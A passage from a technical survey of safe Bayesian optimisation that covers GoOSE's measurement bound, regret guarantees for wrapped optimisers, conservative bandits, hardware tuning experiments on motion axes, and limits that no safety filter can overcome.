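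Hübotter and colleagues describe a weakness in GoOSE's approach. Early in a run, the optimiser has little data about f, so GP-UCB may suggest an option that is both poor and far from the safe region. GoOSE will then typically keep measuring until every certified query is known to within ε. In the meantime, the optimiser receives no new data about f and cannot suggest another option.

Their alternative measures whichever safe query gives the most information about all the options that could still be both safe and best, rather than about a single suggestion. This avoids fixing on one distant option, but the rule that picks the measurements needs a model of f as well as of q, so the user can no longer plug in any optimiser without changing the filter.

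*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) builds on GoOSE's goal-directed exploration for robots whose moves have uncertain outcomes. Like GoOSE, it takes its goals from an existing unsafe algorithm.

### How many measurements it can take

The second half of GoOSE's main theorem limits the number of safety measurements. Let N be the number of queries that would be reachable if the filter could learn q exactly. The limit t* is the smallest whole number for which

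t* / (β²γ) ≥ C·N/ε², where C = 8/ln(1 + 1/R²).

Here R is again the noise scale, and β and γ take their values after t* measurements. With probability at least 1 − δ, the filter has no undecided options left after at most t* safety measurements. By then it has certified every option in the reachable safe set at accuracy ε, and it has not certified any option that would be out of reach even with exact knowledge of q.

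The proof starts with a single query. Suppose the filter has measured it n times by time t, and its interval now has width w. Intervals never widen, so the width was at least w on each of those n occasions, and n·w² is no more than the sum of the squared widths. Each squared width is at most 4β² times the model's variance at that moment. The variances cannot add up to much, because every measurement of an uncertain value yields information and γ caps the total information available. The result is

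w² ≤ Cβ²γ/n.

A query therefore needs at most about T = Cβ²γ/ε² measurements before its interval is no wider than ε, after which GoOSE never measures it again.

The filter measures only certified queries, which all lie among the N reachable ones as long as its intervals are correct. It can therefore make at most about N·T measurements in total, and t* is derived from this bound.

The filter has finished exploring when it runs out of things to measure. To see why, suppose the interval at every certified query is no wider than ε, but some x in the reachable safe set is still uncertified. Some step on the way to x must lead out of the certified set, so we can take x to be the first option beyond it. Then some certified z satisfies q(z) − L·d(x, z) − ε ≥ 0. The interval at z contains q(z), so lₜ(z) ≥ q(z) − ε. Hence lₜ(z) − L·d(x, z) ≥ 0, which means x passes the pessimistic test and the filter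 would already have certified it. Therefore, as long as a reachable option is uncertified, either the safe set grows or there is still something to measure.

That last step comes from SafeMDP, but the counting argument is new. The SafeMDP proof bounds the length of each period in which the safe set stays the same. That works because SafeMDP always measures the most uncertain expander, whereas GoOSE may measure a different point, depending on its heuristic. Turchetta and colleagues therefore count the measurements at each query over the whole run. The order of the measurements does not affect this count, so the bound holds for any heuristic, even a useless one. A good heuristic settles suggestions sooner but does not improve the worst-case bound.

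SafeOpt and StageOpt have bounds of nearly the same form, with N + 1 in place of N. GoOSE's advantage is that it may never come near its bound. It could have to map the whole reachable region if the optimiser suggests options all over the domain, but it leaves most of the region unmapped if the optimiser soon settles on a small area.

The bound is far too loose for planning how many measurements to take. With the earlier values B = 2.3, R = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, and with ε = 0.1, T would be about 4,700 even if γ stayed at its value after a single measurement. For 625 reachable options, that is nearly three million measurements. Averaging repeated readings at one query would reach the same accuracy after about 50 readings, using the same β. The bound is so much larger because the proof averages the squared widths over all visits to a query, including the first, when the interval was still very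 wide.

The limit is finite only if β²γ grows more slowly than the number of measurements. This always holds for GoOSE on a finite list of options, where, as Sui and colleagues note, γ grows at most logarithmically with the number of measurements. It is not guaranteed for filters that build their intervals differently. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) proves a similar theorem for other kinds of noise but does not show that its intervals widen slowly enough for the limit to be finite.

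Because N counts individual options, the bound sets no limit when the settings vary continuously. Engineers usually deal with this by laying a grid over the settings. With 25 values per setting, two settings give 625 options, but six give about 244 million. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) calls gridding prohibitive even in moderate dimensions. A coarser grid reduces N but removes intermediate options like c, without which the filter could not reach b.

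Later methods avoid the grid. The same 2025 paper proposes a variant of GP-UCB that searches the continuous space from several random starting points and keeps a slope-based safety test. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) also works on continuous domains, and alternates between measurements that enlarge the safe set and those that help locate the best option in it. Hübotter and colleagues prove that their method eventually gets within any chosen margin of the best reachable option, including on continuous domains.

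## Does the wrapped optimiser keep its performance guarantee?

GP-UCB and similar optimisers have a proof that their average regret shrinks towards zero, but the proof assumes that the system tries whatever they suggest, and GoOSE delays some suggestions and refuses others. Turchetta and colleagues argue that the guarantee still holds, based on a corollary of their main theorem. The corollary applies to deterministic optimisers, which always make the same suggestion when given the same measurements. According to the corollary, there is a fixed set S such that the suggestions GoOSE allows are exactly the ones the same optimiser would have made if S had been its list of options from the start. S contains the whole reachable safe set at accuracy ε, and only options that would be reachable with exact knowledge of q. Beyond the restriction to S, the filter adds only its own measurements, of which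 there are at most t*.

This is enough to preserve a regret guarantee. Suppose the optimiser's total regret after n trials on a fixed list is at most R(n), and no query scores more than D below the best option in S. If we count the filter's measurements as trials too, the wrapped run's total regret is at most R(n) + D·t*. The second term does not grow with n, so the average regret still shrinks towards zero. This may take a long time, since the worst-case t* in the earlier example was nearly three million.

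### Which optimisers the corollary covers

The published one-sentence proof relies on the fact that the optimistic set must end up inside the pessimistic set after finitely many safety measurements. From then on, the optimiser's list stops changing and the filter passes every suggestion. But the corollary also covers trials made while the list was still changing, and for these the optimiser needs a further property.

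Optimisers that score each option and suggest the one with the highest score, such as GP-UCB, have this property. If such an optimiser suggests x from a list of 100 options, it would still suggest x if we deleted any of the other 99. So if x is in S, the optimiser would also have suggested x from S alone. The trial then produces the same measurement in both cases, so the scores change in the same way and the next permitted suggestion is the same. Refused suggestions don't affect the scores because they produce no measurement of f.

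The corollary can fail even when the optimiser is deterministic. Suppose the options are the numbers 1 to 9, and the optimiser always suggests the median of those it has not tried. It starts with 5, which is the seed, so GoOSE allows the trial immediately. Later the filter removes 8 and 9 because it cannot certify them. Given only the options 1 to 7 from the start, the same optimiser would have begun with 4. If 1 to 7 are exactly the reachable options, both at accuracy ε and with exact knowledge of q, then S has to be 1 to 7 and the corollary is false for this optimiser. Real optimisers can have the same problem, because many start with a few trials whose positions depend on the available range, over which they are evenly spread.

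The accuracy term ε causes a subtler problem, even for optimisers that maximise a score. Only the optimistic test subtracts ε, so a certified option can fail it once the intervals are narrow. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the system has tried a certified option x. Later measurements show that q(x) is at most 0.06, and no neighbour is safe enough to keep x in the optimistic set. The optimiser can then no longer suggest x, even if x is the best option it has found. No fixed list reproduces this behaviour. S must contain x because the optimiser tried it, but an optimiser given S as its list would have kept suggesting x. The filter can also drop an option and later certify it.

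Keeping every tried option on the list and never restoring a removed option would fix both problems. Neither rule affects safety, because the pessimistic set still determines what the system may try.

With those rules in place, "any optimiser" means any optimiser that meets four conditions:

- It accepts a list of options that shrinks during the run.
- It scores each option using only its own measurements of f, regardless of what else is on the list, and breaks ties in a fixed order. One version of GP-UCB widens its intervals when there are more options, so it would have to keep using the original number.
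- Its performance proof holds for whatever list S turns out to be. Proofs for gradient methods usually assume a convex set of options, and S may have gaps.
- It can wait. GoOSE may make many safety measurements before it allows a suggestion, so f must not change in the meantime.

Random choices are acceptable if they don't depend on the list. For example, Thompson sampling draws a random function that fits the data and suggests the option where that function is highest, so it maximises a random score.

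### Redirecting a suggestion instead of delaying it

A filter that makes the optimiser wait can't be used when the objective changes every round, as it does when running a power network while prices move. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) gives a method for such problems. When its filter cannot certify a suggestion, it tries a certified query instead, so the optimiser never has to pause.

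Each query has a loss between 0 and 1, which may change arbitrarily from round to round. Regret is the gap between the total loss and that of the best single query that is safe in every round. The method assumes that the true q belongs to a known class of functions, rather than assuming a kernel norm bound. Conditions outside the optimiser's control may also vary between rounds, and the seed set must be safe under all of them.

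Each round has four steps:

1. A regression method has predicted the value of q at each query tried so far. The filter keeps the candidates that stay close enough to those predictions.
2. The filter builds an optimistic set of queries that are safe according to at least one remaining candidate, and a pessimistic set of queries that are safe according to all of them.
3. The optimiser recommends a query from the optimistic set, or a probability distribution over several.
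4. A *mapping* moves the recommendation into the pessimistic set. The system tries the result, and the filter receives a noisy measurement of q.

The regression method must guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its squared prediction errors sum to at most a known number ρ. The filter keeps every candidate whose squared distances from the predictions sum to at most ρ. The true q passes this test with the same probability, and when it does, any query that is safe under every remaining candidate is safe. As with GoOSE, the safety argument does not depend on what the optimiser recommends.

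The regret bound holds with probability at least 1 − 3δ over T rounds:

Regret ≤ κ · min over α of {αT + 20ρE(α)/α} + R_opt + √(2T ln(1/δ))

R_opt is the optimiser's own regret when it chooses from the optimistic sets. The best safe query is in all of these sets, so the optimiser could have recommended it in any round. The last term accounts for unlucky draws when the optimiser recommends a distribution and the filter picks a query at random.

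The first term is the extra loss from trying the certified query instead of the recommended one. The *width* at a query is the largest disagreement about q there between the remaining candidates. The number κ is the most extra loss the mapping can cause per unit of width at the query tried. If κ is small, the filter gives up performance only when the query it tries will provide information about q.

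The expression in braces limits the total width over the run. It depends on ρ and on the *eluder dimension* E(α). This is the length of the longest sequence of queries in which, at every query, some two candidates differ by more than about α despite nearly agreeing on all the earlier ones. For linear functions of d settings, E(α) is proportional to d ln(1/α), because about d well-chosen measurements determine the function. If the candidates include functions that are identical except that each dips at a different query, two of them can agree on all the earlier queries and still differ at the next, so E(α) is about as large as the number of queries.

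A smaller α reduces αT but increases the other term. If E were constant, the best choice of α would make their sum 2√(20ρET). The extra regret due to safety then grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors, as long as κ stays bounded and ρ grows only logarithmically. Whether a mapping with a small enough κ exists depends on the problem, and Sridharan and Yoo prove that in some problems no safe method can achieve low regret.

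### Scaling a suggestion until it is safe

In the linear case, a query x is a vector of d numbers, and it is safe when w·x ≤ b, where b is known and the weights w are unknown. The seed set contains every query of length at most b, so its radius is b.

The optimiser recommends a query, and the filter multiplies it by the largest factor γ ≤ 1 that makes it certifiable. Suppose b = 1 and w·x for the recommended query ranges from 0.8 to 1.5 across the remaining candidates. The query might be unsafe, so the filter scales it by γ = 2/3. The range is now 0.53 to 1, so the scaled query is safe under every candidate.

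The filter only needs to shrink a query slightly when the candidates give similar values of w·x. The recommendation comes from the optimistic set, so w·x is at most b for at least one candidate. If the candidates' values differ by at most W there, none exceeds b + W, so multiplying the query by b/(b + W) always keeps it within the limit b for every candidate. In the example, W = 0.7 and this rule gives a factor of 0.59, slightly smaller than the 2/3 needed.

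The same inequality bounds κ. Suppose no query is longer than D, and the loss changes by at most G per unit of distance. Scaling by γ moves the query by at most (1 − γ)D, so it adds at most GD(1 − γ) to the loss. The width at the scaled query is γW. Dividing one by the other gives

GD(1 − γ)/(γW) = GD(1/γ − 1)/W ≤ GD/b.

The scaled query tests the same combination of weights that was in doubt, but with a smaller input. A fixed fallback would be just as safe but might provide no information about that combination. For example, at the origin, w·x is zero whatever the weights are.

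For linear losses, the total regret is of order (d/b)√T, up to logarithms. The bound contains the square root of the product of ρ and the eluder dimension, which are both roughly proportional to d, so it has a factor of d. Halving the seed radius doubles the bound. Sridharan and Yoo extend the result to m linear constraints, with a further factor of m in the bound, if the filter gets a measurement of each constraint.

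An earlier method, from Chaudhary and Kalathil's *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Safety Constraints* (2021), explores first and optimises afterwards, rather like StageOpt. It starts from one known safe query and tries small random variations of it for a fixed number of rounds. It then estimates the weights, builds a cautious safe set and runs gradient descent inside it. Its regret grows like T^(2/3). After T₀ rounds of exploration, the estimation error is about 1/√T₀, which adds regret of about that size in every later round. The total regret is roughly T₀ + T/√T₀, which is lowest when T₀ is about T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000, though the constant factors also matter.

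### What the regret bound leaves out

After each round, Sridharan and Yoo's optimiser learns what the loss of every query would have been. This is realistic when the loss depends on a price that everyone can see afterwards, but a drone flight reveals the score of only one setting. *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (2025) addresses *bandit* problems, in which the learner sees only the result of its own choice. Its algorithm fits the constraint to all the data so far by least squares, and its regret bound doesn't involve the eluder dimension.

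The method also assumes that a query has no effect on later rounds, so it does not cover a moving robot. Regret bounds for systems with states do exist in special cases. *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* (2026) proves one for linear systems with quadratic costs, also using a pessimistic set.

The method needs an optimiser that achieves low regret even when an adversary changes its list of options every round. Sridharan and Yoo prove that such an optimiser exists for a wide range of losses, but they construct one, based on gradient descent, only for linear losses. For a finite list of options, they get a bound by assuming that any two candidates for q differ noticeably on some seed query. The filter can then identify the true q without leaving the seed set, which removes most of the difficulty.

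The regression method is also hard to replace. *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts* (2026) suggests that a neural network could do the regression in its own, related method. But besides making predictions, Sridharan and Yoo's filter must also find the highest and lowest values of q that any remaining candidate allows, which is easy for linear functions and very hard for neural networks. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) similarly argues that methods allowing no violations at all need confidence sets that a general regression method does not supply. Its own guarantee instead limits the total violation over the run, without letting safe rounds cancel out unsafe ones.

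GoOSE and Sridharan and Yoo's method both assume that the constraint q is fixed. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025) lets it change slowly. In the simplest version, the algorithm sees the full objective and constraint after each round. It solves that round's problem with the safety limit tightened by a small margin, and uses the solution in the next round. The margin covers the change in the constraint, so no query is unsafe. The regret is of order √(VT), where V is the total change in both functions over the run.

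### Safety as keeping up with a baseline

In some applications, a single bad trial does no lasting harm as long as total performance never falls too far behind that of a trusted default. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a fictional company that wants to experiment with its website but must never fall more than 10% behind its usual revenue. If the default earns μ per round on average, the total after t rounds must be at least (1 − α)μt for every t, where α is the tolerated loss.

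The filter tracks a budget, the amount by which the total exceeds this minimum. Suppose μ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, so the company must average at least 0.45 per round. Each round of the default adds 0.05 to the budget. An untried alternative might earn nothing, which would reduce the budget by 0.45, so it takes nine rounds of the default to build up enough budget for one experiment.

This filter doesn't need q to be smooth or the alternatives to resemble the default. Because rewards cannot be negative, the company knows the most it can lose on a single trial and can accumulate enough reward beforehand to cover that loss.

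Wu and colleagues combined the filter with UCB, which works like GP-UCB but estimates each option separately. Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, follows UCB's choice if the budget will stay at or above zero under a cautious estimate, and otherwise uses the default. With K alternatives, the safety condition adds regret of order K/(αμ), up to logarithmic factors, and this barely grows with the length of the run. They also proved that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. In simulations with four alternatives, Conservative UCB eventually performed nearly as well as UCB.

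A wrapper can also be used with other algorithms, even if an adversary sets the rewards of the alternatives, as long as the default's reward is fixed and known. The wrapper allows the algorithm's choice whenever the total reward would stay at or above the required minimum even if this round earned nothing. The total therefore never falls below the minimum, however badly the algorithm performs.

The performance guarantee does depend on the algorithm, which must have a regret bound R(t) that holds at all times with high probability. The best option earns at least as much as the default, so the algorithm's own total is at least μt − R(t). Once αμt exceeds R(t), the algorithm earns enough on its own and the filter stops intervening. If R(t) = 5√t in the website example, this takes about 10,000 rounds. Ignoring logarithms again, the extra regret is of order K/(αμ)², which is worse than for Conservative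 UCB. Wu and colleagues left open whether the gap is real or only a weakness of their analysis.

*A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) converts standard algorithms even more simply, by running the default for a while and then letting the algorithm run freely. Wu and colleagues had considered this and rejected it because it took too many rounds of the default to save enough to cover the algorithm's regret over the whole run. With a regret of 5√t and a run of a million rounds, that means 100,000 rounds of the default.

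Yang and colleagues noticed that much less is enough. Suppose the best option earns 0.6, which is 0.15 above the required average of 0.45. After t rounds on its own, the algorithm is behind the minimum by at most

5√t − 0.15t.

This peaks at about 42 when t is 278 and is negative after about 1,100 rounds. Each round of the default saves 0.05, so about 830 rounds save enough to cover the peak, however long the run is. The default earns 0.1 less than the best option, so the extra regret is only about 83. Yang and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, up to constants and logarithms, and apply the same reasoning to several kinds of bandit problem and to reinforcement learning.

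The saving makes the method less robust. Nothing checks the algorithm after the initial period, so a bug or a wrong regret bound can break the safety guarantee. The calculation also requires knowing how much better the best option is than the default. When this is unknown, Yang and colleagues use a filter that checks every suggestion, but it relies on lower confidence bounds that the optimiser must supply. If those bounds are wrong, the filter can let through too many bad trials. GoOSE and the wrapper for adversarial rewards don't have this weakness.

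Later work varies both the condition and the feedback. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) checks the total only at set times, as a manager might do every few days, and proves that less performance is lost to the condition as the checks become rarer. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) studies learners that see only which of two options someone prefers. In the linear case, the performance lost by staying close to the baseline still doesn't grow with the length of the run, but the proof had to change because an earlier argument relied on numerical losses. In *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026), the baseline picks among the options at random, so the learner gains information even in baseline rounds.

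*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter condition, requiring the expected reward in every round to be at least 1 − α times the baseline's. The learner can no longer use reward from earlier rounds to offset a bad trial, so it again needs evidence about an untried option before choosing it. That evidence comes from assuming that rewards are linear.

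## How much does the wrapper save in optimisation experiments and on machines?

The worst-case bounds for GoOSE and competing methods have almost the same form, so GoOSE's theorem does not guarantee that it needs fewer measurements, and only experiments can show a saving. Turchetta and colleagues ran the first such experiments on random functions, comparing GoOSE, with GP-UCB as its optimiser, against SafeOpt and StageOpt.

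The experiments used 40 functions of one setting, each with 200 options, and 10 functions of two settings, each on a 25 by 25 grid. Each function was both the objective and the constraint, and an option was safe if it scored at least zero. The functions came from a Gaussian process, the kind of model that all three algorithms rely on, and the measurement noise was only about 1% of the functions' typical size. The experiments used a β of 3 instead of the theorem's value.

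The team compared average regret over all trials, including GoOSE's own safety measurements. GoOSE's regret shrank faster than either rival's, and its lead was larger in two dimensions than in one. Turchetta and colleagues attribute this to the trials the rivals spend at the edge of the safe region, which don't help to find the optimum. In one dimension, a safe interval has only two ends, however long it is, but a safe square of 15 by 15 options has 56 on its edge, a quarter of the total. With four settings, a safe region 15 options wide in each dimension would have 44% of its options on the edge.

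This test favours GoOSE because, when the objective and the constraint are the same function, the rivals' measurements at the edge of the safe set score low and add a lot of regret. An engineer who cares only about the final setting would mind losing those trials but not their low scores.

### When the best option is hard to reach

Hübotter and colleagues used a measure closer to that engineer's, scoring each algorithm on the option it would recommend if the run stopped at that point. They compared GoOSE, again paired with an upper-confidence-bound optimiser, against SafeOpt and their own method, which gathers information about all the options that could still be best. Andreas Krause is an author of both papers, so the comparison is not fully independent, but it is unfavourable to GoOSE.

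In the first task, the objective and the constraint were again the same function, this time with 500 options. An algorithm could find the best option only by expanding the safe set far beyond where it started, and GoOSE's way of expanding it failed. GoOSE also failed on a simulated quadcopter with four adjustable gains, one for each rotor. The quadcopter had to fly to a target and hover there without coming within half a metre of the ground. A standard constrained optimiser broke the height limit in an average of 1.6 of its first 50 trials, while Hübotter and colleagues' method never broke it.

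On the third task, the safe region was round and the best options lay towards its north-east edge. GoOSE concentrated its measurements in that direction, as intended, whereas SafeOpt spread them more evenly.

Part of the trouble was the slope limit L. Unlike Turchetta and colleagues, Hübotter and colleagues used the slope rule in their experiments. They estimated L from the model, and they say such estimates are usually too cautious. But a poor estimate doesn't fully explain the result, because SafeOpt was much slower than their method on the first task and the quadcopter even with the true L.

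The other problem is that GoOSE looks only one step ahead when it chooses expanders, so it ignores measurements that would help several steps later. A version of SafeOpt that doesn't use L but has the same one-step limit also failed on the first task, which suggests this limit matters a lot.

The cleanest evidence about goal-directed exploration comes from comparing two versions of Hübotter and colleagues' method. One gives equal weight to every option that could still be best, and the other favours the likelier ones. Favouring likelier options was faster on the island, but equal weighting was faster where the safe set was hard to expand. Since the versions differ only in their targets, neither L nor the one-step limit can explain the difference in speed.

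These tasks show that using the same function for the objective and the constraint is not enough to give GoOSE an advantage. The best option must also be reasonably easy to reach. The tasks do not measure how often GoOSE fails, because the team designed the two artificial ones to expose weaknesses in existing methods.

### Tuning a rotating drive

*Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization* (König, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) describes the first hardware test, by a team that included two of GoOSE's developers. They tuned three controller gains on a rotational axis drive, a positioning device common in semiconductor manufacturing, to reduce the average tracking error, with limits on vibration and on the largest tracking error.

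GoOSE needed changes to make it practical. The modified version uses the confidence intervals to certify options as safe and estimates the slope locally from the model. It tests whether candidates belong to the optimistic set as the optimiser searches, instead of computing the whole set.

Ten simulated runs compared GoOSE with constrained Bayesian optimisation, which allows unsafe trials. Both methods reached the same average error, 0.00125 degrees. GoOSE broke no limits but took a median of 35.5 trials, about twice the 18 that constrained Bayesian optimisation took. Of the latter's trials, 27.8% broke a limit, some by a wide margin.

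On the real drive, the team ran 50 trials at each of five values of a fixed part of the controller, so that the best gains kept changing. GoOSE did not converge within the 50 trials at the first value, but it needed only 16 at the last, because measurements from the earlier conditions were still informative. In a second experiment, the team wrapped elastic bands around the axis to increase friction. The tracking error rose, then returned almost to its earlier level within ten trials. Neither experiment broke a limit.

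This record depended on König and colleagues giving the model the changing condition as an extra input. They repeated some of the experiments without it. In one simulation, the drive carried a light load, then a heavy one, then the light one again. The heavy load damped vibrations, so the filter certified aggressive gains. When the light load returned, the filter still classed those gains as safe, and the drive broke both limits several times. Some trials on the real drive also broke a limit when the model lacked this input. Engineers therefore need to know which conditions matter and be able to measure them.

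### A nanometre-precision axis

König, Krishnadas and colleagues (2024), none of whom wrote the original GoOSE paper, worked on a faster version in *Adaptive Bayesian Optimization for High-Precision Motion Systems*. They tuned four gains on a linear axis with nanometre-precision sensors. Their main concern was computing time, which grew with every trial in the 2021 version. They removed the slow part, the search for expanders, and let the optimiser choose only from certified options.

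The safe set still has to grow, so the team set up the model of f to make any unexplored option look at least as good as the best physically possible result. The optimiser then prefers certified options it knows little about, which usually lie near the edge of the safe set. The drawback is that safe exploration now depends on how the optimiser models f, so a user can no longer plug in just any optimiser.

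Each of the two versions ran for 135 trials, with the payload switching between 0.4 and 2 kg every 15 trials. They converged at about the same speed, and the simplified version did slightly better. After three changes of payload, both found the new optimum almost immediately. On this machine, at least, measuring towards a specific suggestion had no visible advantage over a well-tuned search inside the certified set.

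In another experiment, the simplified version learned from 300 trials with random step lengths. The settings it found performed better than those from the machine's built-in autotuning, and neither set broke the vibration limit. The team also recorded a grid of 1,900 trials and interpolated between the best settings. The interpolated settings often broke the limit, and a 6 mm step, which was not on the grid, made the axis unstable and triggered the emergency stop.

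The claim of no violations here covers only the settings the algorithm finally chose, not every trial. The algorithm also resumes learning whenever it detects a violation, so König and colleagues evidently allowed for the possibility of violations.

### Reusing data from earlier jobs

All these results depend on the kernel's length scale and variance, which engineers often set by trial and error. If they assume that q is smoother than it is, the filter may certify unsafe options, but if they are too cautious, it learns slowly. In *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022) set both values using data from similar jobs. Their method, SaMBO, chooses the values that give the narrowest intervals that still contain enough of the earlier measurements. It then trains neural networks on the same data to give the models of f and q a better starting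 point.

The team tested the first step by running GoOSE for 200 trials with each of many kernel settings. There were no violations with any setting whose intervals were wide enough for the earlier data.

They then tuned three gains on a real linear axis used for inspecting silicon wafers. Each job used a different step size, from 10 micrometres to 10 millimetres. With models learned from 20 earlier jobs, GoOSE found near-optimal gains on new jobs faster than it did without them. SafeOpt improved in the same way, and none of the methods exceeded the vibration limit.

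SaMBO tunes faster, but it first needs data from earlier jobs. It used 8,000 earlier trials, 400 per job, which the team collected by running SafeOpt with cautious settings. Collecting this much data makes sense for a manufacturer that repeatedly tunes the same kind of machine, but not for someone with a single drone. Smaller amounts of data also helped on a simulated problem, where doubling the number of jobs helped more than doubling the trials per job. Rothfuss and colleagues warn that the method may be unsafe if there is too little data or if the new job differs systematically from the old ones.

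GoOSE also reportedly took less computing time than SafeOpt. On simulated functions that were quick to evaluate, 200 steps of GoOSE took eight or nine minutes, while SafeOpt's runs took between 15 minutes and an hour and a half.

### How much the clean records prove

The lack of violations is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for a guarantee about whole runs. Ten independent runs without a violation are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26% per run, and 20 such runs with a rate of up to 14%. Showing that the rate is below 1% at the same confidence would take about 300 runs without a violation.

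The absence of violations also doesn't favour GoOSE over its rivals, since none of SafeOpt's trials broke the limit in the SaMBO experiments either. *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) used a grid-free version of SafeOpt to tune an axis from the same manufacturer. *PACSBO* (2024) used a different safe algorithm, which doesn't need a kernel norm bound in advance, to tune two gains for balancing a real pendulum upright, and it had no failures during exploration.

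The size of the improvement is harder to judge because these studies mostly compare the tuned controller with the best setting on a grid or with other tuning methods, not with the initial controller. They also tune only two to four gains. Rothfuss and colleagues knew of no safe Bayesian optimisation method that had succeeded on a high-dimensional problem with safety constraints.

### When goal-directed exploration pays

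Goal-directed exploration saves the most when the best option lies well inside the safe region and the optimiser soon heads towards it. The filter can then ignore most of the edge. If the best option lies on the edge, the filter has to explore that part but can still skip the rest. The best option may lie on the edge more often for machines, since aggressive controllers often perform better until the machine begins to vibrate.

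The wrapper is not worthwhile when the optimiser keeps suggesting options that the filter cannot certify, because ruling out even one distant suggestion can take most of the work of mapping the safe region.

Measuring f during safety trials could reduce this waste. Many machines allow this, and the 2021 version for the rotating drive records both f and safety. The optimiser then has more data for its next suggestion, although the filter must still decide first whether the current one is safe. Models learned from earlier jobs, as in SaMBO, should also help by making the first suggestions less wild.

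A user could even let the optimiser replace its suggestion after every safety measurement. The safety guarantee and the limit on safety measurements would still hold, because a new suggestion only changes the filter's priorities, and both hold for any priorities.

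## What can no safety filter do, however well it is built?

GoOSE failed on some test problems because of how it chose its measurements, and a different method solved them. Other limits apply to every filter, because in those cases no safe trial can supply the evidence needed to certify safety.

The simplest limit is that no filter can guarantee a safe first trial without a seed set, meaning one or more settings already known to be safe. Suppose there are ten settings, exactly one is safe, and nobody knows which. Whatever rule the filter follows, even a random one, it must pick at least one of the settings first with a probability of at most 10%. If that setting is the safe one, the first trial fails at least 90% of the time. The filter can avoid this only by never trying anything. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, therefore call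 a known safe action "absolutely necessary" when the constraint applies from the first round.

A seed is not enough if the safety of one setting is unrelated to the safety of another, because the filter can then learn whether an untried setting is safe only by trying it. Pacchiano and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can solve this problem while staying safe with high probability. Knowing that q is continuous doesn't help by itself, since a continuous function can fall arbitrarily steeply between two settings. The filter needs a numerical bound, such as a limit on q's slope or on its kernel norm.

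Both obstacles come from requiring every trial to be safe. If only the expected cost in each round has to stay within a limit, a filter can learn about unrelated actions by trying them at random. Suppose costs lie between 0 and 1, the limit is 0.5, and the known safe action costs 0.2. The filter can try an unknown action with probability 0.375 and otherwise use the safe one, because the expected cost is at most 0.625 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 1 = 0.5. The unknown action may still cost 1 when tried, so this method is unsuitable for a drone that must not crash.

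### A safe seed that reveals nothing

Learning can also fail when there is a seed and the constraint is as smooth as possible. In an example from Sridharan and Yoo, a query x is safe when w·x ≤ 0, where the unknown weights w have length at most 1. The seed set contains only x = 0.

A measurement at zero returns w·0 = 0 plus noise for any weights w, so every w is still possible after a million trials. Any other query x would be unsafe if the weights pointed in the same direction as x, so the filter can never certify it. With a single setting between −1 and 1, everything on one side of zero is safe. A tiny step in either direction would show which side, but that step is itself unsafe if it goes the wrong way. If the best score is at the safe end, the filter loses the same amount in every round.

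Sridharan and Yoo's method has everything it needs here except a seed strictly inside the limit. Standard algorithms can optimise the loss and estimate a linear constraint, and the eluder dimension is small, but the seed sits exactly on the limit. In the linear case described earlier, the limit b was positive, so the filter could measure away from zero and learn the weights. The filter's regret bound in that case tends to infinity as b approaches zero.

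### When exact knowledge is not enough

Sridharan and Yoo prove a general version of this result. As before, the candidates are the functions that q could be under the stated assumptions. Let P be a set of safe queries that includes the seeds, and suppose two things are true:

- Exact knowledge of q on P would not certify anything else. For every query outside P, some candidate agrees with q everywhere on P but makes that query unsafe.
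- Every query in P is worse than the best safe query by at least c.

Then every safe algorithm loses at least c per round, so its regret after T rounds is at least cT.

To prove this, we can give the algorithm all of P as its seed set, which can only help it. While it stays inside P, it sees only noisy values of q there, from which it could at best work out the exact values. Even those would not show that any query outside P is safe. The algorithm therefore never leaves P, and it loses at least c in every round. More computing power or a better choice of measurements would not change this.

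The options z, a and b in the earlier worked example fit this description. Even with q(z) and q(a) known exactly, the slope limit allowed q(b) to be −0.03, so no filter can certify b without more information about q. If b is safe and scores 10, while the better of z and a scores 8, every filter with only this information loses at least 2 per trial. A filter with more information, such as a kernel norm bound on q, might certify b.

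The proof assumes that a safe algorithm tries only queries it can certify, as every filter described so far does when it demands high-probability safety. An algorithm that only has to keep its overall failure probability below δ could instead try a query it can't certify. Suppose there are 100 queries outside P, and each candidate makes just one of them unsafe. Trying one of the 100 at random fails with a probability of at most 1%, which is within the limit of δ = 0.01. If the trial succeeds, the algorithm has found a new safe query without first certifying it.

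Sridharan and Yoo also prove the other direction, which is harder. Their filter relies on a rule for replacing recommendations that adds little loss compared with the width, which is how much the candidates disagree about the query tried. Suppose instead that under every replacement rule, the extra loss minus some fixed multiple of the width averages at least c in the long run. Then a set like P must exist, and no other safe method can succeed either.

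The proof finds P by running the filter under one rule. If any certified query is within c of the best safe one, the filter uses it. Otherwise, the filter measures the certified query where the candidates disagree most. The first case can never arise, because using such a query from then on would bring the average below c, so the filter spends the whole run measuring. With a finite eluder dimension, the disagreement over certified queries shrinks towards zero, so in the limit the measurements determine q exactly on all of them. The filter still can't certify anything better, and those certified queries make up P.

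This impossibility result assumes that the loss is the same in every round, and it holds even if the learner knows that loss in advance, including the loss of the best safe query. More restrictively, it also assumes that every unsafe query has exactly the same loss as the best safe one. The result concerns only the long run, so it does not show how close Sridharan and Yoo's method comes to the best possible performance in a few hundred trials.

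### What a little violation buys

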